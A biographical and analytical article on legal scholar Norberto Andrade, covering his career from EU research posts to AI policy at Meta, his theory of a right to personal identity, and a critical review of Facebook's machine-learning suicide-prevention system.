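# Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade: from European technology law to AI policy at Meta

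## Training, career and present work

Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade, whose name also appears as Norberto Andrade and Norberto de Andrade, is a legal scholar and technology policy adviser. He earned his first law degree in Lisbon, wrote a doctorate on the legal protection of personal identity, and did research for the European Commission before moving into the American technology industry. From 2016 to 2023 he worked on privacy and then AI policy at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). There he founded Open Loop, a programme in which companies test draft AI rules before legislators adopt them. He now runs POLIPRO.AI Consulting and teaches at IE Law School in Madrid.

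Most of the dates in his career come from one staff profile, *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*, on the site of IE University, the Spanish university to which the law school belongs. Shorter biographies on university and conference sites repeat one another almost word for word, so they probably come from a text that Andrade supplied. They list his posts in the same order but differ on some titles and on what he does now. A few dated documents, such as the library record of his thesis, settle some of these differences.

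### Education and European posts

Andrade earned a law degree at the University of Lisbon, then a master's in international relations and European studies at the Central European University in Hungary, in 2004 according to IE University. He earned a second master's in 2007 at the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate institution that European states set up for research in law and the social sciences. IE University lists this degree as an LL.M., the usual professional master's in law, while the institute's notice of a lecture he gave, *Technology Frontier Talk on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists it as a Master of Research in European, international and comparative law.

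His doctorate came from the same institute. In his thesis, *The Right to Personal Identity in the Information Age*, he argues that the law should protect identity through a right separate from privacy and data protection (the rules on how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people). Giovanni Sartor supervised the thesis. The other examiners were Miguel Poiares Maduro, also of the institute, Yves Poullet of the University of Namur, and Jon Bing of the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law. IE University dates the degree to 2011, but the institute's record of the thesis (Gomes de Andrade, 2012), which is better evidence, dates the defence to 24 February 2012. He may have finished the text in 2011.

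Before or during his doctoral research, he worked for ANACOM, Portugal's national regulator for electronic communications. Later biographies give his title there as Legal Policy and International Relations Manager, while an older one, at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, describes him as a legal expert in telecommunications. The biographies don't date the post, but it probably came before 2010, since they list his jobs from latest to earliest and put ANACOM last.

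That year he became a Scientific Officer at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service. He worked at its Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville until 2013, where his subjects included electronic identity, the digital means people use to prove who they are to online services. He was already researching closely related questions there when he defended his thesis.

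### Fellowships and the move to industry

He held two fellowships around the end of his time in Seville and in the years after it. From 2012 to 2014 he was a Legal Foresight Research Fellow at the Hague Institute for the Internationalisation of Law. Legal foresight uses the methods of future studies to explore what rules a society may need under conditions that do not exist yet. From 2013 to 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Law and Technology at the University of California, Berkeley, law school.

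IE University also lists him as an affiliate scholar of the Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Stanford Law School, from 2014. He has kept the affiliation through several job changes. The centre's own entry gives his rank as Junior Affiliate Scholar and does not indicate a teaching post at Stanford. Its biography still places him at Berkeley and in The Hague.

His first work for a technology organisation overlapped with his time at Berkeley. In 2014 and 2015 he contributed to public policy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. IE University calls him "Lead Public Policy Contributor"; the other biographies leave out "Lead". He then spent 2015 and 2016 at Workday, an American company that sells software for managing staff and finances. CogX's *Norberto Andrade*, an undated technology festival speaker page from his early years at Facebook, gives his Workday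 title as Global Data Privacy Program Manager, while IE University's later profile gives it as Global Privacy and Public Policy Manager. The CogX page is closer to the events and describes a narrower job, concerned with how a company handles personal data.

### Facebook and Meta, 2016–2023

IE University lists him as Director of AI Policy at Meta from 2016 to 2023, but pages from those years show that he held at least two other titles first.

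The earliest was Privacy and Public Policy Manager, working in Menlo Park, California. He held it when he spoke to law students at IE at the end of one January, according to IE University's *Norberto Andrade on Policy, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Facebook*, which gives no year. IE University's fuller account, *A Talk by Dr Norberto Andrade from Facebook*, mentions that the company had just announced its privacy principles. Facebook first published those in January 2018, in a post by its chief privacy officer, Egan (2018), *Giving You More Control of Your Privacy on Facebook*, so the talk almost certainly took place that month.

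His work moved towards AI before his job title reflected the change. The CogX page describes him as working "at the intersection of Privacy and Public Policy", with over 12 years of experience. *PhD Norberto Andrade*, his speaker page for the Rise of AI conference, still gives his title as Privacy and Public Policy Manager, but credits him with over 15 years of experience and replaces privacy with AI and ethics in describing his work. Both pages list him as a former visiting scholar at the Singapore Internet Research Centre of Nanyang Technological University, a position IE University dates to 2017. Only the Rise of AI page mentions his teaching at IE, which began in 2018.

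By 11 January 2021 he was Global Policy Lead for Digital and AI Ethics, the title with which he signed the company's announcement of Open Loop, *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (Meta AI, 2021). He used the title again on 20 April 2021, when he lectured online for the European University Institute. According to the lecture programme, which gives some idea of the post, Andrade was to compare how countries and regions were setting out to regulate AI and automated decisions, and then present Facebook's own projects, including Open Loop and a call for papers on AI ethics in the Global South.

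The directorship is harder to date. It appears in profiles that describe him as a former employee, so he presumably received the title between April 2021 and his departure in 2023. IE University's profile adds that he "established and led the company's global AI Policy team" and had a key role in regulatory strategy on two EU laws, the AI Act, which covers artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms. That profile is the only source for both claims. The second is consistent with the dates of the AI Act, which the EU proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, so negotiations were under way during his last years at Meta.

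The first claim needs more caution, because Meta has had at least one other Director of AI Policy. *Erica Finkle*, a biography on the website of ITIF, an American technology policy institute, gives the same title to a lawyer and policy specialist who joined Facebook in 2017 and has also led a team and developed the company's positions on AI. The two may have held the title one after the other, or at the same time with different duties. Finkle's biography does not contradict Andrade's, but it shows that his title does not prove he set up the whole function.

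### What the work involves

Andrade explained the job in the 2018 talk at IE, beginning with a distinction between technology, law and policy. He called technology a "brute force for creation" and traced the word to the Greek *techne*, the art or skill of making things. Law, in his account, is the normative force that regulates technology and determines what should and should not exist. Policy stands between them and reconciles competing interests, with the help of research into where the technology is heading. The scheme owes something to his fellowship in legal foresight, and it anticipates the idea behind Open Loop that lawmakers should learn how a rule works before they make it final.

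He then explained to an audience of lawyers how machine learning works. A system trained on many pictures of cars learns to recognise cars in new pictures, without a programmer writing a rule for each case. The technique goes back to the 1950s, he said, but it was spreading only now because data had become plentiful, computers had become more powerful, and policymakers had begun to pay attention.

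He described several kinds of job in AI policy. Some people do research, proposing and assessing strategies for the short and long term. Others negotiate with governments and industry and put the results into practice. Others advise companies on creating products and setting the policies that go with them. The typical questions he gave were whether automated systems leave people a meaningful role, whether there should be a universal basic income, and how AI will affect employment, justice and civil rights. For further advice, he referred the students to 80,000 Hours, a website on choosing a career that does good, which had a guide to careers in AI strategy and policy.

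He spoke positively about Facebook, saying that it gave users educational tools on how its AI worked and told them openly when it changed its algorithms. He was describing his own employer, and the two accounts of the talk, both by the host university, record no challenge from the audience. Egan's post, from the same weeks, shows the setting in which a privacy manager at the company worked. Facebook was holding workshops for small businesses on the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect that May. It also ran "Design Jams", where designers, developers, privacy experts and regulators worked together on ways to explain data use to the public. Open Loop later brought companies and regulators together in a similar way, but focused on draft rules.

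Meta's job advertisements describe the more senior work in plainer terms. In an undated advertisement, *Director, AI Policy*, Meta offered $243,000 to $308,000 a year for a post in Washington and wanted the person it hired to be a "bridge of understanding and advocacy" linking its policy staff with the teams that build its products. The duties in a 2026 advertisement for a more junior post, *AI Policy Manager*, include developing the company's positions on AI, dealing with academics and civil society groups, and preparing responses to new questions of governance. Neither advertisement is for Andrade's post, but both show that people in such jobs represent the company's interests to outsiders as well as advising its engineers. This is relevant context for what he wrote about regulation while Meta employed him.

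### After Meta

The date of his departure, 2023, again comes from IE University. The university's *Regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2024), the notice for a masterclass he taught in Madrid on 30 October 2024, describes him as "ex-Meta". Yet OECD.AI's *Norberto Andrade*, an undated profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, still lists him as Meta's Global Policy Lead for Digital and AI Ethics. He held that title before the directorship, so the entry is most likely out of date. IE University's own site is also inconsistent, giving that post in the present tense on one page about its digital law observatory and in the past tense on another.

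Two dates in the IE profile are more puzzling, given that he left Meta in 2023. The profile lists him as founder and chief executive of POLIPRO.AI Consulting from 2021. He may have set up the firm early and left it dormant, or run it on the side, or the year may be wrong. The profile also lists him as leader of Open Loop, which Meta funded, until 2024. In *Laura Galindo*, an undated speaker page from Rise of AI, a Meta policy manager describes herself as the programme's leader, while the Datasphere Initiative's *Norberto de Andrade* still gives the role to him. He may have kept some part in Open Loop for a time after 2023, but the profiles do not show when he handed it over.

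POLIPRO.AI advises governments and technology companies on AI policy, governance and regulation. In 2024 Andrade also co-founded Lexstream, where he is chief strategist. IE University describes Lexstream as an "immersive platform" that uses AI to give access to expert knowledge, a promotional description with little detail about the product. The trade magazine *Iberian Lawyer* places the company in the legal technology market. Its article on AI tools for law firms, Paiva's *The legaltech shift*, names another co-founder, Francisco de Abreu Duarte, among the experts.

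Much of Andrade's other work is teaching. According to IE University, he has been an adjunct professor at IE Law School since 2018 and an academic director of its executive courses since 2021. He teaches privacy and digital ethics, AI regulation and digital governance, and directs two programmes for practising professionals. One covers AI-powered legal practice, and the school announced him as the speaker at an online presentation for it on 21 October 2025 in IE University's *Informative Session AI-Powered Legal Practice Program (AI-Week)* (2025). The other covers AI governance, law, policy and technology, and he was due to present it to prospective students on 25 March 2026, according to IE University's *Informative Session Q&A* (2026). Católica Law School's *Norberto de Andrade* lists him as a professor at the law school of the Catholic University of Portugal in Lisbon, though the courses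 it names are the ones he teaches in Madrid.

He is also a Senior Fellow of the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation concerned with how data crosses borders. In his statement there, he writes of an "untapped potential for policy experimentation" and wants to test ways of handling data across borders in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. He also gave the keynote that closed the academic year of IE's digital law observatory on Monday 1 July, probably in 2024. IE University's *The IE–ECIJA Digital Law Observatory concludes the academic year* reports that he called for more experimental regulation of AI, particularly sandboxes, and warned about the possible effects of deepfakes and biometric data on personal identity, the subject of the thesis he had defended in Florence twelve years earlier.

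## Legal scholarship on identity, privacy and data protection

Between 2010 and 2014, Andrade published a series of legal studies developing the central claim of his thesis, that a separate right to identity is necessary because existing law leaves gaps when other people, companies or machines misrepresent someone. He applied the idea to automated profiling, old information online and electronic identity (eID).

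### The right to personal identity

Before Andrade wrote about the right to identity, Italian courts had recognised a right not to have one's identity distorted in social life, especially in the mass media. De Hert (2008), in *A right to identity to face the Internet of Things?*, had also proposed a human right to identity, partly because he feared that networked machines would sort people into profiles without their knowledge. In his thesis, Andrade traces the right from Roman times, calls it "a lost right" in the subtitle, and rebuilds it to cover digital, genetic and neural information.

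The rebuilt right lets people have their identifying attributes registered and expect others to recognise them by those attributes. They can object when someone misrepresents them, and they can hold several identities online, for example under pseudonyms. They can also delete an identity and start again, which includes the right to be forgotten. Registration matters because people without a civil identity struggle to claim any other right. Gutwirth (2009), in *Beyond identity?*, repeats a UNICEF estimate that 41% of births worldwide, some 50 million babies, went unregistered.

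Andrade extends the idea of starting again beyond the internet, writing of an "eventual" right to alter one's genes or edit one's memories. He had already discussed human genetic manipulation and the right to identity in a 2010 article. He sees identity as multiple and always changing, which leads him to define the right as one to be different "not only from others but also from oneself".

He treats the right to be represented as one wishes as the same thing as the right not to be misrepresented, but a portrayal can violate the first without violating the second. For example, a fraudster may wish to appear honest, and an accurate newspaper report frustrates that wish without misrepresenting him.

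### Two tests for three rights

Andrade (2011), in *Data Protection, Privacy and Identity*, distinguishes the rights to data protection, privacy and identity by two tests, one of which is whether a right is substantive or procedural. A substantive right protects an interest that people and society value, while a procedural right sets the rules for protecting it, as he explains in *Oblivion*, an article from around the time of his thesis defence. He classes privacy and identity as substantive and data protection as procedural, since its rules on transparency, access and proportionality serve identity, security and freedom of religion as well as privacy. He therefore thinks it a mistake to reduce data protection to privacy.

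The other test, which he calls "alethic" from the Greek word for truth, concerns whether the information is true. Privacy, in his deliberately narrow sense, protects seclusion, so only the exposure of a true private fact can breach it. Identity concerns the picture of a person that reaches the public, so a false picture can breach it. For example, crediting someone with achievements that are not theirs violates their identity, even though it does no harm to their reputation.

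He uses profiling as his case study. Suppose an insurer finds in anonymised records that people who live in a certain district and shop at night have more accidents, and then charges a careful driver more because she fits the pattern. By the truth test, the harm is to her identity, because the insurer has treated her as a reckless driver, which she is not, without exposing any private fact about her.

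By the procedural test, data protection law should give her the means to find out and object. But the 1995 Data Protection Directive, then in force, covered only information about identifiable people. FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, warned that the directive might not apply once a profiler had anonymized the data. People could then not see what the profiler knew about their group or control how the profile was made. Andrade concluded that the directive should explicitly name the right to identity, and that the law should also regulate some uses of non-personal data.

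The gap is smaller than it first looks. When the insurer applies the pattern to a named customer, it is handling personal data, so data protection law covers that step. The law may not cover the earlier work of building the pattern.

Under the truth test, the driver's case would move from identity to privacy if she really were reckless, even though the insurer would have done exactly the same thing. This is a problem for someone who cannot see the prediction and so cannot know which right to invoke.

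### The right to be different from oneself

The right to be forgotten lets people have old personal information removed from websites or search results. Most writers treated it as a branch of privacy. Gutwirth had pointed out that the disputes mostly concern public facts, such as someone's part in a crime as a victim or witness, and that privacy rights do not protect these. Gomes de Andrade accepts this objection and uses it to argue for basing the right on identity instead.

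Andrade argues that the right to be forgotten is procedural, because it gives people a step to take, so it must serve some substantive right. That right cannot be privacy, because the information is already public. Defamation law does not help either, because the information need not be false or damaging to reputation. The right to be forgotten instead concerns information that was once accurate but has become misleading with time. A photo from a drinking party or an unfortunate tweet can be genuine and still give a wrong idea of who someone is now. Removing it protects a person's interest in being different from their past self. He adds that the law already lets people change their name, nationality and sex, so a right to delete part of one's past would be consistent with existing law.

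This argument does not fit easily with the truth test, because the party photo is true, yet he assigns it to identity. He avoids the difficulty by describing such information as no longer truthful but not necessarily false, which adds a middle category to a simple division between true and false.

He sets limits on the right, mostly from existing law. Recent news, facts of historical importance and information about the conduct of public figures should stay available. Nobody could demand deletion while a prosecution or a claim for debt was still possible, so the right would never apply to serious crimes that have no limitation period. A manager who once abused a post for money could not hide this from the next employer. He also suggests that anonymising records may often be enough, without deleting them, for example in monitoring public health.

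Google was then resisting an order from the Spanish data protection authority to remove almost 100 links, and argued that systematic removal would compromise the objectivity of the internet. Andrade found this argument unconvincing coming from a company that ranks pages with secret algorithms.

Andrade also argues, less convincingly, that basing the right to be forgotten on identity would stop the 1995 directive's household exemption from applying. The exemption covered people who handled data for purely personal or household purposes, which may have put many posts on social networks out of the directive's reach. It limits the directive's scope whatever interest lies behind a request. Andrade himself classes the right to be forgotten as a data protection right, so legislators would still have had to rewrite the exemption.

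### Electronic identity in Europe

At the JRC he turned to a more practical problem. Citizens of one EU country could rarely use their national eID to access public services in another. In *Electronic Identity in Europe*, Gomes de Andrade, Monteleone and Martin (2013) argue that the necessary technology already existed but Europe lacked "legal interoperability", meaning national laws that work together. This part of the report reuses a chapter that Gomes de Andrade published alone in 2012. He returned to the subject in *Electronic Identity* (2014), a short co-written book.

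The evidence that law was the main obstacle is fairly strong. Some countries issued national eID cards, while the United Kingdom and Ireland had no identity card scheme at all. Some used one personal number for many purposes, which others, including Germany, Hungary and Portugal, considered unconstitutional. No EU law defined an electronic identity or set out the duties of the companies that vouch for one. It was unclear whether the EU had the power to legislate, because the treaty article on identity cards dealt with borders and required unanimity. However, the same account also describes a basic technical barrier, which is that the internet has no built-in way to establish who is communicating.

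They propose eight principles for a European framework: user-centricity, multiple identities, anonymity and pseudonymity, unlinkability, negotiation, portability, a single authentic source for each piece of identity data, and technological assistance.

- Pseudonymity would be the default in most commercial dealings. A shop needs to know a few attributes, such as a customer's age, address and means of payment, but seldom needs their civil identity. The law would define when someone may lift the pseudonym.
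- Unlinkability keeps a person's identities apart. In Austria, a one-way mathematical function turns a citizen's source number into a different identifier for each sector of government. Officials can recognise the citizen within one sector but cannot lawfully match the records of two.
- Portability would let people take their identity information with them, including a reputation. Someone with good ratings on one network usually has to start from nothing on the next.

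The theory of the thesis matters most for portability. A right to present oneself to others gives a reason to let people move information from one company to another, while a right to seclusion does not. Pseudonymity and unlinkability owe more to engineering, and the authors took much of the content of both from prototypes such as those of PRIME, an EU-funded project on privacy and identity management.

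They also considered whether governments could accept social network log-ins. They thought this suitable only for low-risk services, and insisted that no state should force citizens to register with a company.

### Young users and the charge of paternalism

In another part of the report, Gomes de Andrade and colleagues ask whether data protection law still suited the people it protected. They rely mainly on a Eurobarometer survey from late 2010 of 26,574 people aged 15 and over in the 27 EU member states. Among those aged 15 to 24, 84% used social networks, against 52% overall, and 41% thought disclosing personal data was unavoidable, against 28% overall. But this group was also more likely to change their privacy settings, and the authors argue that young people do care about privacy and want finer control over who sees what.

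They argue that the law's assumptions did not match how young people behaved online. It required organisations to collect as little data as possible, while young people shared freely and gained from it. It treated data as flowing from individuals up to companies, when much of it now passed between individuals. It relied on repeated requests for consent, which did not fit how people browsed. They warn that the law risked becoming paternalistic, "rigidly protecting citizens from the consequences of their own actions". They propose that the impact assessments the Commission carries out before proposing major laws on digital technology should include data on how young people actually behave.

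The proposal is sensible, but the case for looser rules is weaker. One survey cannot show whether its youngest respondents will keep their habits as they age. The authors cite a Berkeley study of American adults aged 18 to 24, who knew little about how far the law protected their privacy, and acknowledge that young people may be too optimistic about it. If people share freely because they believe the law protects them, their behaviour is not a reason to protect them less. The authors also assert, without evidence, that consumers overwhelmingly appreciate advertising based on their behaviour.

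### Facial recognition on Facebook

Gomes de Andrade and colleagues take a much stricter line on facial recognition. In December 2010, Facebook introduced Photo Tag Suggestions, which compared new photos with ones that users had already tagged and proposed names for the people in them. The feature was on by default, and users had to find out about it before they could switch it off. Gomes de Andrade and colleagues reject this kind of opt-out consent for biometric data, partly because users would think they were trusting their friends when they were really trusting the company.

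Their hardest case is a person with no account whose friends upload several photos of her. The system may build a biometric profile from the photos without her consent, and she has no settings to change. Even for members, removing a tag does not solve the problem, because the analysis can continue in the background. It was also unclear whether deleting a photo deleted the biometric data drawn from it.

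After pressure from regulators in Hamburg and Ireland, Facebook turned the feature off for new users in the EU. The authors wrote that it "supposedly" deleted existing templates in October 2012. They wanted prior consent, clearer notices and better access to stored biometric data, and suggested technical measures such as expiry dates for photos. They also discussed letting users pay to avoid biometric collection, but noted that people who could not afford it would have to give up their privacy.

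This demand for active consent is hard to reconcile with the complaint about constant requests for it. The two positions are consistent only if the law reserves its strictest rules for sensitive data, such as biometrics. Andrade joined Facebook three years after the report appeared.

### Does a separate right add anything?

Gutwirth raised the most serious objections to a right to identity before Andrade had finished his thesis, in reply to De Hert and another legal scholar, Corien Prins. He argued that a legal right needs a definable object and that identity has none, because people change with every encounter. Judges would have to decide which expressions of identity deserve protection, and their rulings would fix what ought to stay open to change. He compared such a right to a right to friendship, which would destroy the freedom that friendship depends on. In his view, liberty and a broad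 right to privacy already protect people's freedom to become who they choose.

Andrade's theory partly answers this. He shares Gutwirth's view of identity as a process, and the right he describes protects change rather than a fixed self. But someone who asks a court to remove an old article must still persuade a judge that it misrepresents them now, and the judge needs some standard other than the claimant's wishes.

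The dispute depends largely on how widely one defines privacy. Andrade defines it narrowly, which leaves a large gap for identity to fill. The European Court of Human Rights defines private life much more broadly and has used it to protect names, gender identity and the right to know one's parents. De Hert shows that this protection can be weak. In *Stjerna v. Finland* (1994), a man wanted to change a surname that Finnish speakers misspelled and mocked. The court accepted that his name was part of his private life but required him to prove serious inconvenience, and he lost. De Hert thinks that a true liberty right would have required the state to justify its refusal.

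Later judgments on the right to be forgotten support Gutwirth. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice relied on the existing rights to privacy and data protection to hold that people can have a search engine remove links to true, lawfully published information that is no longer relevant. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights also relied on the right to private life when it allowed an order requiring a newspaper to anonymise an old online report of a fatal car accident. Andrade thought privacy could not cover public, outdated facts, but courts have protected people against the continued availability of such facts without a separate right to identity. His account still explains why keeping these facts available can wrong someone better than privacy understood as seclusion does.

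The case for a separate right looks stronger where people want to do something with their identity, such as hold several or move one elsewhere. Others have continued to argue for such a right. In *Calling for the recognition of a right to multiple digital identities*, Levallois-Barth (2020) argues for one of the rights Andrade included in his thesis.

### What EU law adopted

The GDPR kept the household exemption and did not create a right to identity. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, for example when an organisation no longer needs their data or when they withdraw consent, with exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research. The erasure right cannot have originated with Andrade, because the Commission had announced its plans in 2010 and published a draft in January 2012, a month before he defended his thesis.

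Other provisions of the GDPR resemble what he and his colleagues wanted. It gives people a right to move data they have provided to a company, though this right probably doesn't cover ratings by other users. It also includes biometric data used to identify people among the categories with the strictest protection.

In 2014 the EU used its power over the internal market to pass a regulation on eID, known as eIDAS. Member states must accept one another's eID schemes once a government has notified them to the Commission and they meet the required standard. A 2024 revision added the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that lets people prove a single fact, such as their age, without revealing their other details. The revised law protects the use of pseudonyms and, where a service does not need to identify the user, requires techniques that prevent the user's transactions from being linked.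 Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet.

These rules resemble the principles in the JRC report, but that does not show the report influenced them. The report took many of its ideas from earlier research projects, which legislators could also draw on. It raised the question of whether governments might accept identities from social networks, whereas the revised regulation requires the largest online platforms to accept the wallet from users who choose to log in with it.

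## The ethics of Facebook's suicide-prevention system

In 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to search users' posts for signs that the writer might be thinking of suicide. Andrade, then a privacy and public policy manager there, defended the practice in *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (2018), a *Philosophy & Technology* article he wrote with Dave Pawson, Dan Muriello, Lizzy Donahue and Jennifer Guadagno. Muriello was an engineer on the team that made the tools and Guadagno was a Facebook researcher, so the article is the company's account of its own system as it stood in 2018.

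The authors start from expert advice that hearing from people who care is one of the best protections for someone in distress. They consider Facebook, as a network of friends, well placed to make that happen. They divide the development of the tools into four stages: "understanding", "reactive reporting", "queue prioritization" and "proactive reporting".

### How the system worked

Under reactive reporting, other users who were worried by a post could report it. Facebook then showed them ways to help while a trained reviewer looked at the post. In 2017, Facebook extended these tools to live video and let users chat with crisis organisations through Messenger (*Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*).

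In queue prioritisation, software ranked the reports so that reviewers saw the most urgent ones first. Many worrying posts were reported too late or not at all, so Facebook added proactive reporting, in which software searched for such posts itself. Facebook described the method in an engineering post, *Under the hood* (2018).

The engineers began with a list of key phrases, but people also use those phrases when they joke about homework. They switched to using posts that users had previously reported, along with the reviewers' decisions on them. A program cut each post into short chunks of text and counted how often each chunk appeared in the posts reviewers had judged suicidal and in the rest. A new post's score rose for chunks that were more common in the suicidal posts and fell for chunks that were more common in the others.

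One such classifier scored the post and another scored the comments under it. A "random forest", which combines the results of many decision trees, then used both scores and details such as the hour, the day of the week and whether the post was on the writer's own page. The engineers later added a neural network that could recognise related meanings and apply some of what it had learnt in one language to others. Comments were especially informative. Those asking where someone was usually signalled more immediate danger than those offering to talk at any time. In the best version, text accounted for 80% of the weight and circumstances, such as the number of reactions, for 20%.

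Posts that scored high enough went to the team that reviewed users' reports. If a reviewer thought the writer might be at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, it could ask local emergency services to visit, which Americans call a wellness check. In September 2018, Card's *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* counted over 1,000 checks that had begun with proactive detection. By November, the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis, was giving a figure of 3,500, according to Kennedy and Ramirez's *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

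### Missed cases and false alarms

Suicidal posts are a tiny share of everything people write, which makes errors hard to avoid. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical million posts come from people at risk. A model that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send reviewers about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but find only 60 of the posts from people at risk.

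Facebook published no figure for its own threshold, and the engineering post mentions only a "sufficiently high score". The engineers wanted few false alarms so that reviewers could reach people quickly, but they also ran several classifiers together to miss as few cases as possible. According to Card, the early model produced too many false alarms to be useful. The breakthrough came from training it on posts that users had reported and reviewers had then dismissed, so it could distinguish real distress from phrases that only resembled it.

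The model was trained using reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, so it learnt to predict what would worry a reviewer, which may differ from who is in danger. Better engineering could not remove this limit. The model also relied heavily on comments, so it had less information when a lonely person posted and nobody answered.

A false alarm is a small nuisance if the user is only shown a helpline number, but it can do serious harm if it leads to a police visit. Reviewers decided whether to call the police, and Facebook did not publish the criteria they used to confirm a case, as Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) point out in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*.

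### The balances the authors describe

Andrade and his co-authors describe the "competing values and interests" in the design of the tools and the "ethical balances" they reached through particular product decisions.

De Andrade and his co-authors consider whether Facebook should be working on suicide prevention at all. They answer that suicide prevention institutions had approached the company and "highlighted our unique position to help tackle this problem". They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wanted to give people's friends and community tools that could save a life.

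According to Kennedy and Ramirez, Facebook decided for privacy reasons to use only features of the content, and not features tied to an individual user. The model therefore scored a post and the response to it without drawing on a profile of the writer. Facebook thus gave up information that might have made the predictions more accurate.

Facebook chose to leave live broadcasts by people at risk of suicide running, which kept open the chance of rescue but risked viewers watching someone die. Guadagno told BuzzFeed News that friends who were watching could still step in, so that "Live becomes a lifeline". The argument only works if the company responds quickly. Kennedy and Ramirez describe a man who died during a Facebook livestream in 2020, after a friend reported the broadcast several times without success. A recording then spread widely.

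Facebook used software to choose which posts to examine, but had a person decide whether to offer help or call the emergency services. This protects users from a police visit triggered by software alone, but it also means a stranger reads what they wrote.

### Consent and sensitive information

Users could ignore the offers of help but could not opt out of the scanning. Five years earlier, Andrade had rejected even opt-out consent as too weak for Facebook's facial recognition.

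In *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) argue that most users seemed unaware of the system, so accepting Facebook's general terms could not count as informed consent. They want an ethical review before a company collects such data, and they want the company to have legal duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality like a doctor's.

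A defender can reply that an opt-in system would miss many of the people who most need it, since few expect to have a crisis. Halsband and Heinrichs add that illness often causes suicidal thoughts and limits a person's ability to choose freely, which can justify stepping in without consent. This is a good reason to contact someone in danger, but a weaker reason to scan everyone else's posts.

Kennedy and Ramirez reject the assumption that every wish to die comes from illness. They think a single model imposes one culture's view of suicide on users worldwide. They also argue that the system cannot tell whether a post fits the writer's own values, because it was designed to ignore information about the writer. Their objection is stronger against police visits than against offering a helpline number.

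Critics also worry about what the company learns about its users. American medical privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not social networks, even when a network infers something about a user's mental health. The health law scholar Mason Marks, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), warns of stigma and of sensitive data reaching advertisers and data brokers. Card quotes Muriello's response: "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis." But a company that sends the police to someone's home has made a judgement about that person's state of mind, even if it doesn't call this a diagnosis.

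Using only the content of posts does not solve this problem, because the result still concerns a named person. Under the truth test in Andrade's earlier work, a false alarm would harm that person's identity, and a correct alarm that reached the wrong people would harm their privacy.

Facebook left the EU out of the expansion of the system it announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), six months before the GDPR took effect. Celedonia and colleagues write that the EU banned the system because the GDPR requires specific consent for such data, but "banned" is probably too strong, since the exclusion looks more like the company's own decision in anticipation of the law.

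### Whether it prevents harm

The number of wellness checks shows only how often Facebook called for help, not how many of the people involved were in danger or what happened to them afterwards. In *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (2019), the psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett welcomed new approaches to suicide prevention, but pointed out that little was known about the reviewers' qualifications or the outcomes of the 3,500 calls, as The London Economic reported. They wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent, according to CBS News.

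There is some evidence of harm, all from individual cases. According to Advisory Board's summary (2019) of a New York Times report, police alerted by Facebook made one woman go to hospital for an assessment although she said she was not suicidal. Marks also collected cases in which police killed or shot at the person they had come to check on. The calls in those cases came from people who had seen something on social media rather than from Facebook, so the cases show that such visits can be dangerous but not how often Facebook's own calls ended badly. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks concluded that the risks were high and the benefits unclear.

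Davis told MPR News that the company withheld details because people could use them to "play games with the system". Facebook's engineers had already published many of the system's features, and while this risk may justify keeping some secret, it does not justify withholding the rate of false alarms or the results of police visits. Toomey gives a better defence in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, arguing that regulating the system like medicine would be misguided and could sacrifice a useful tool because it is imperfect. But his argument assumes that the tool is useful, which is the point in dispute.

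Later research has not filled the gap. The review *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* (2022) concluded that only large, well-designed studies could show whether such algorithms reduce suicides. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), which tested whether adolescents' posts can predict later suicidal thoughts, explains that besides making accurate predictions, a platform would have to know whether its detection respects people's expectations of privacy and whether stepping in reduces harm.

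Platforms also do not seem to publish their own evaluations. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* (2025) found no evidence that the platforms it examined had tested whether their mental health tools work, though they may have done so internally. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) and noted that the effect of the safety measures Meta and others introduced in 2019 had not yet been fully evaluated. Those measures concern harmful content and links to support more than automatic detection.

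### A company judging its own product

Andrade and his co-authors repeatedly mention Facebook's exchanges with outside experts on suicide prevention. The company continued these after the article appeared, and in *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (2019) it reported regular consultations on questions such as how to handle suicide notes. Such advice can improve a product, but it cannot replace an evaluation by people who have access to the data and are free to publish an unfavourable result.

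Halsband and Heinrichs ask whether a private company is entitled to give this kind of help. They imagine a firm that maintains bridges and has cameras on them. If its staff happen to see someone about to jump, they must call the emergency services, but the firm has no duty to watch around the clock. If it sets up its own rescue service, it enters a sensitive field where public rescuers, unlike the firm, are bound by confidentiality. They argue that Facebook is in the same position. It has no duty to search for people at risk, and its good intentions do not settle whether it is entitled to do so.

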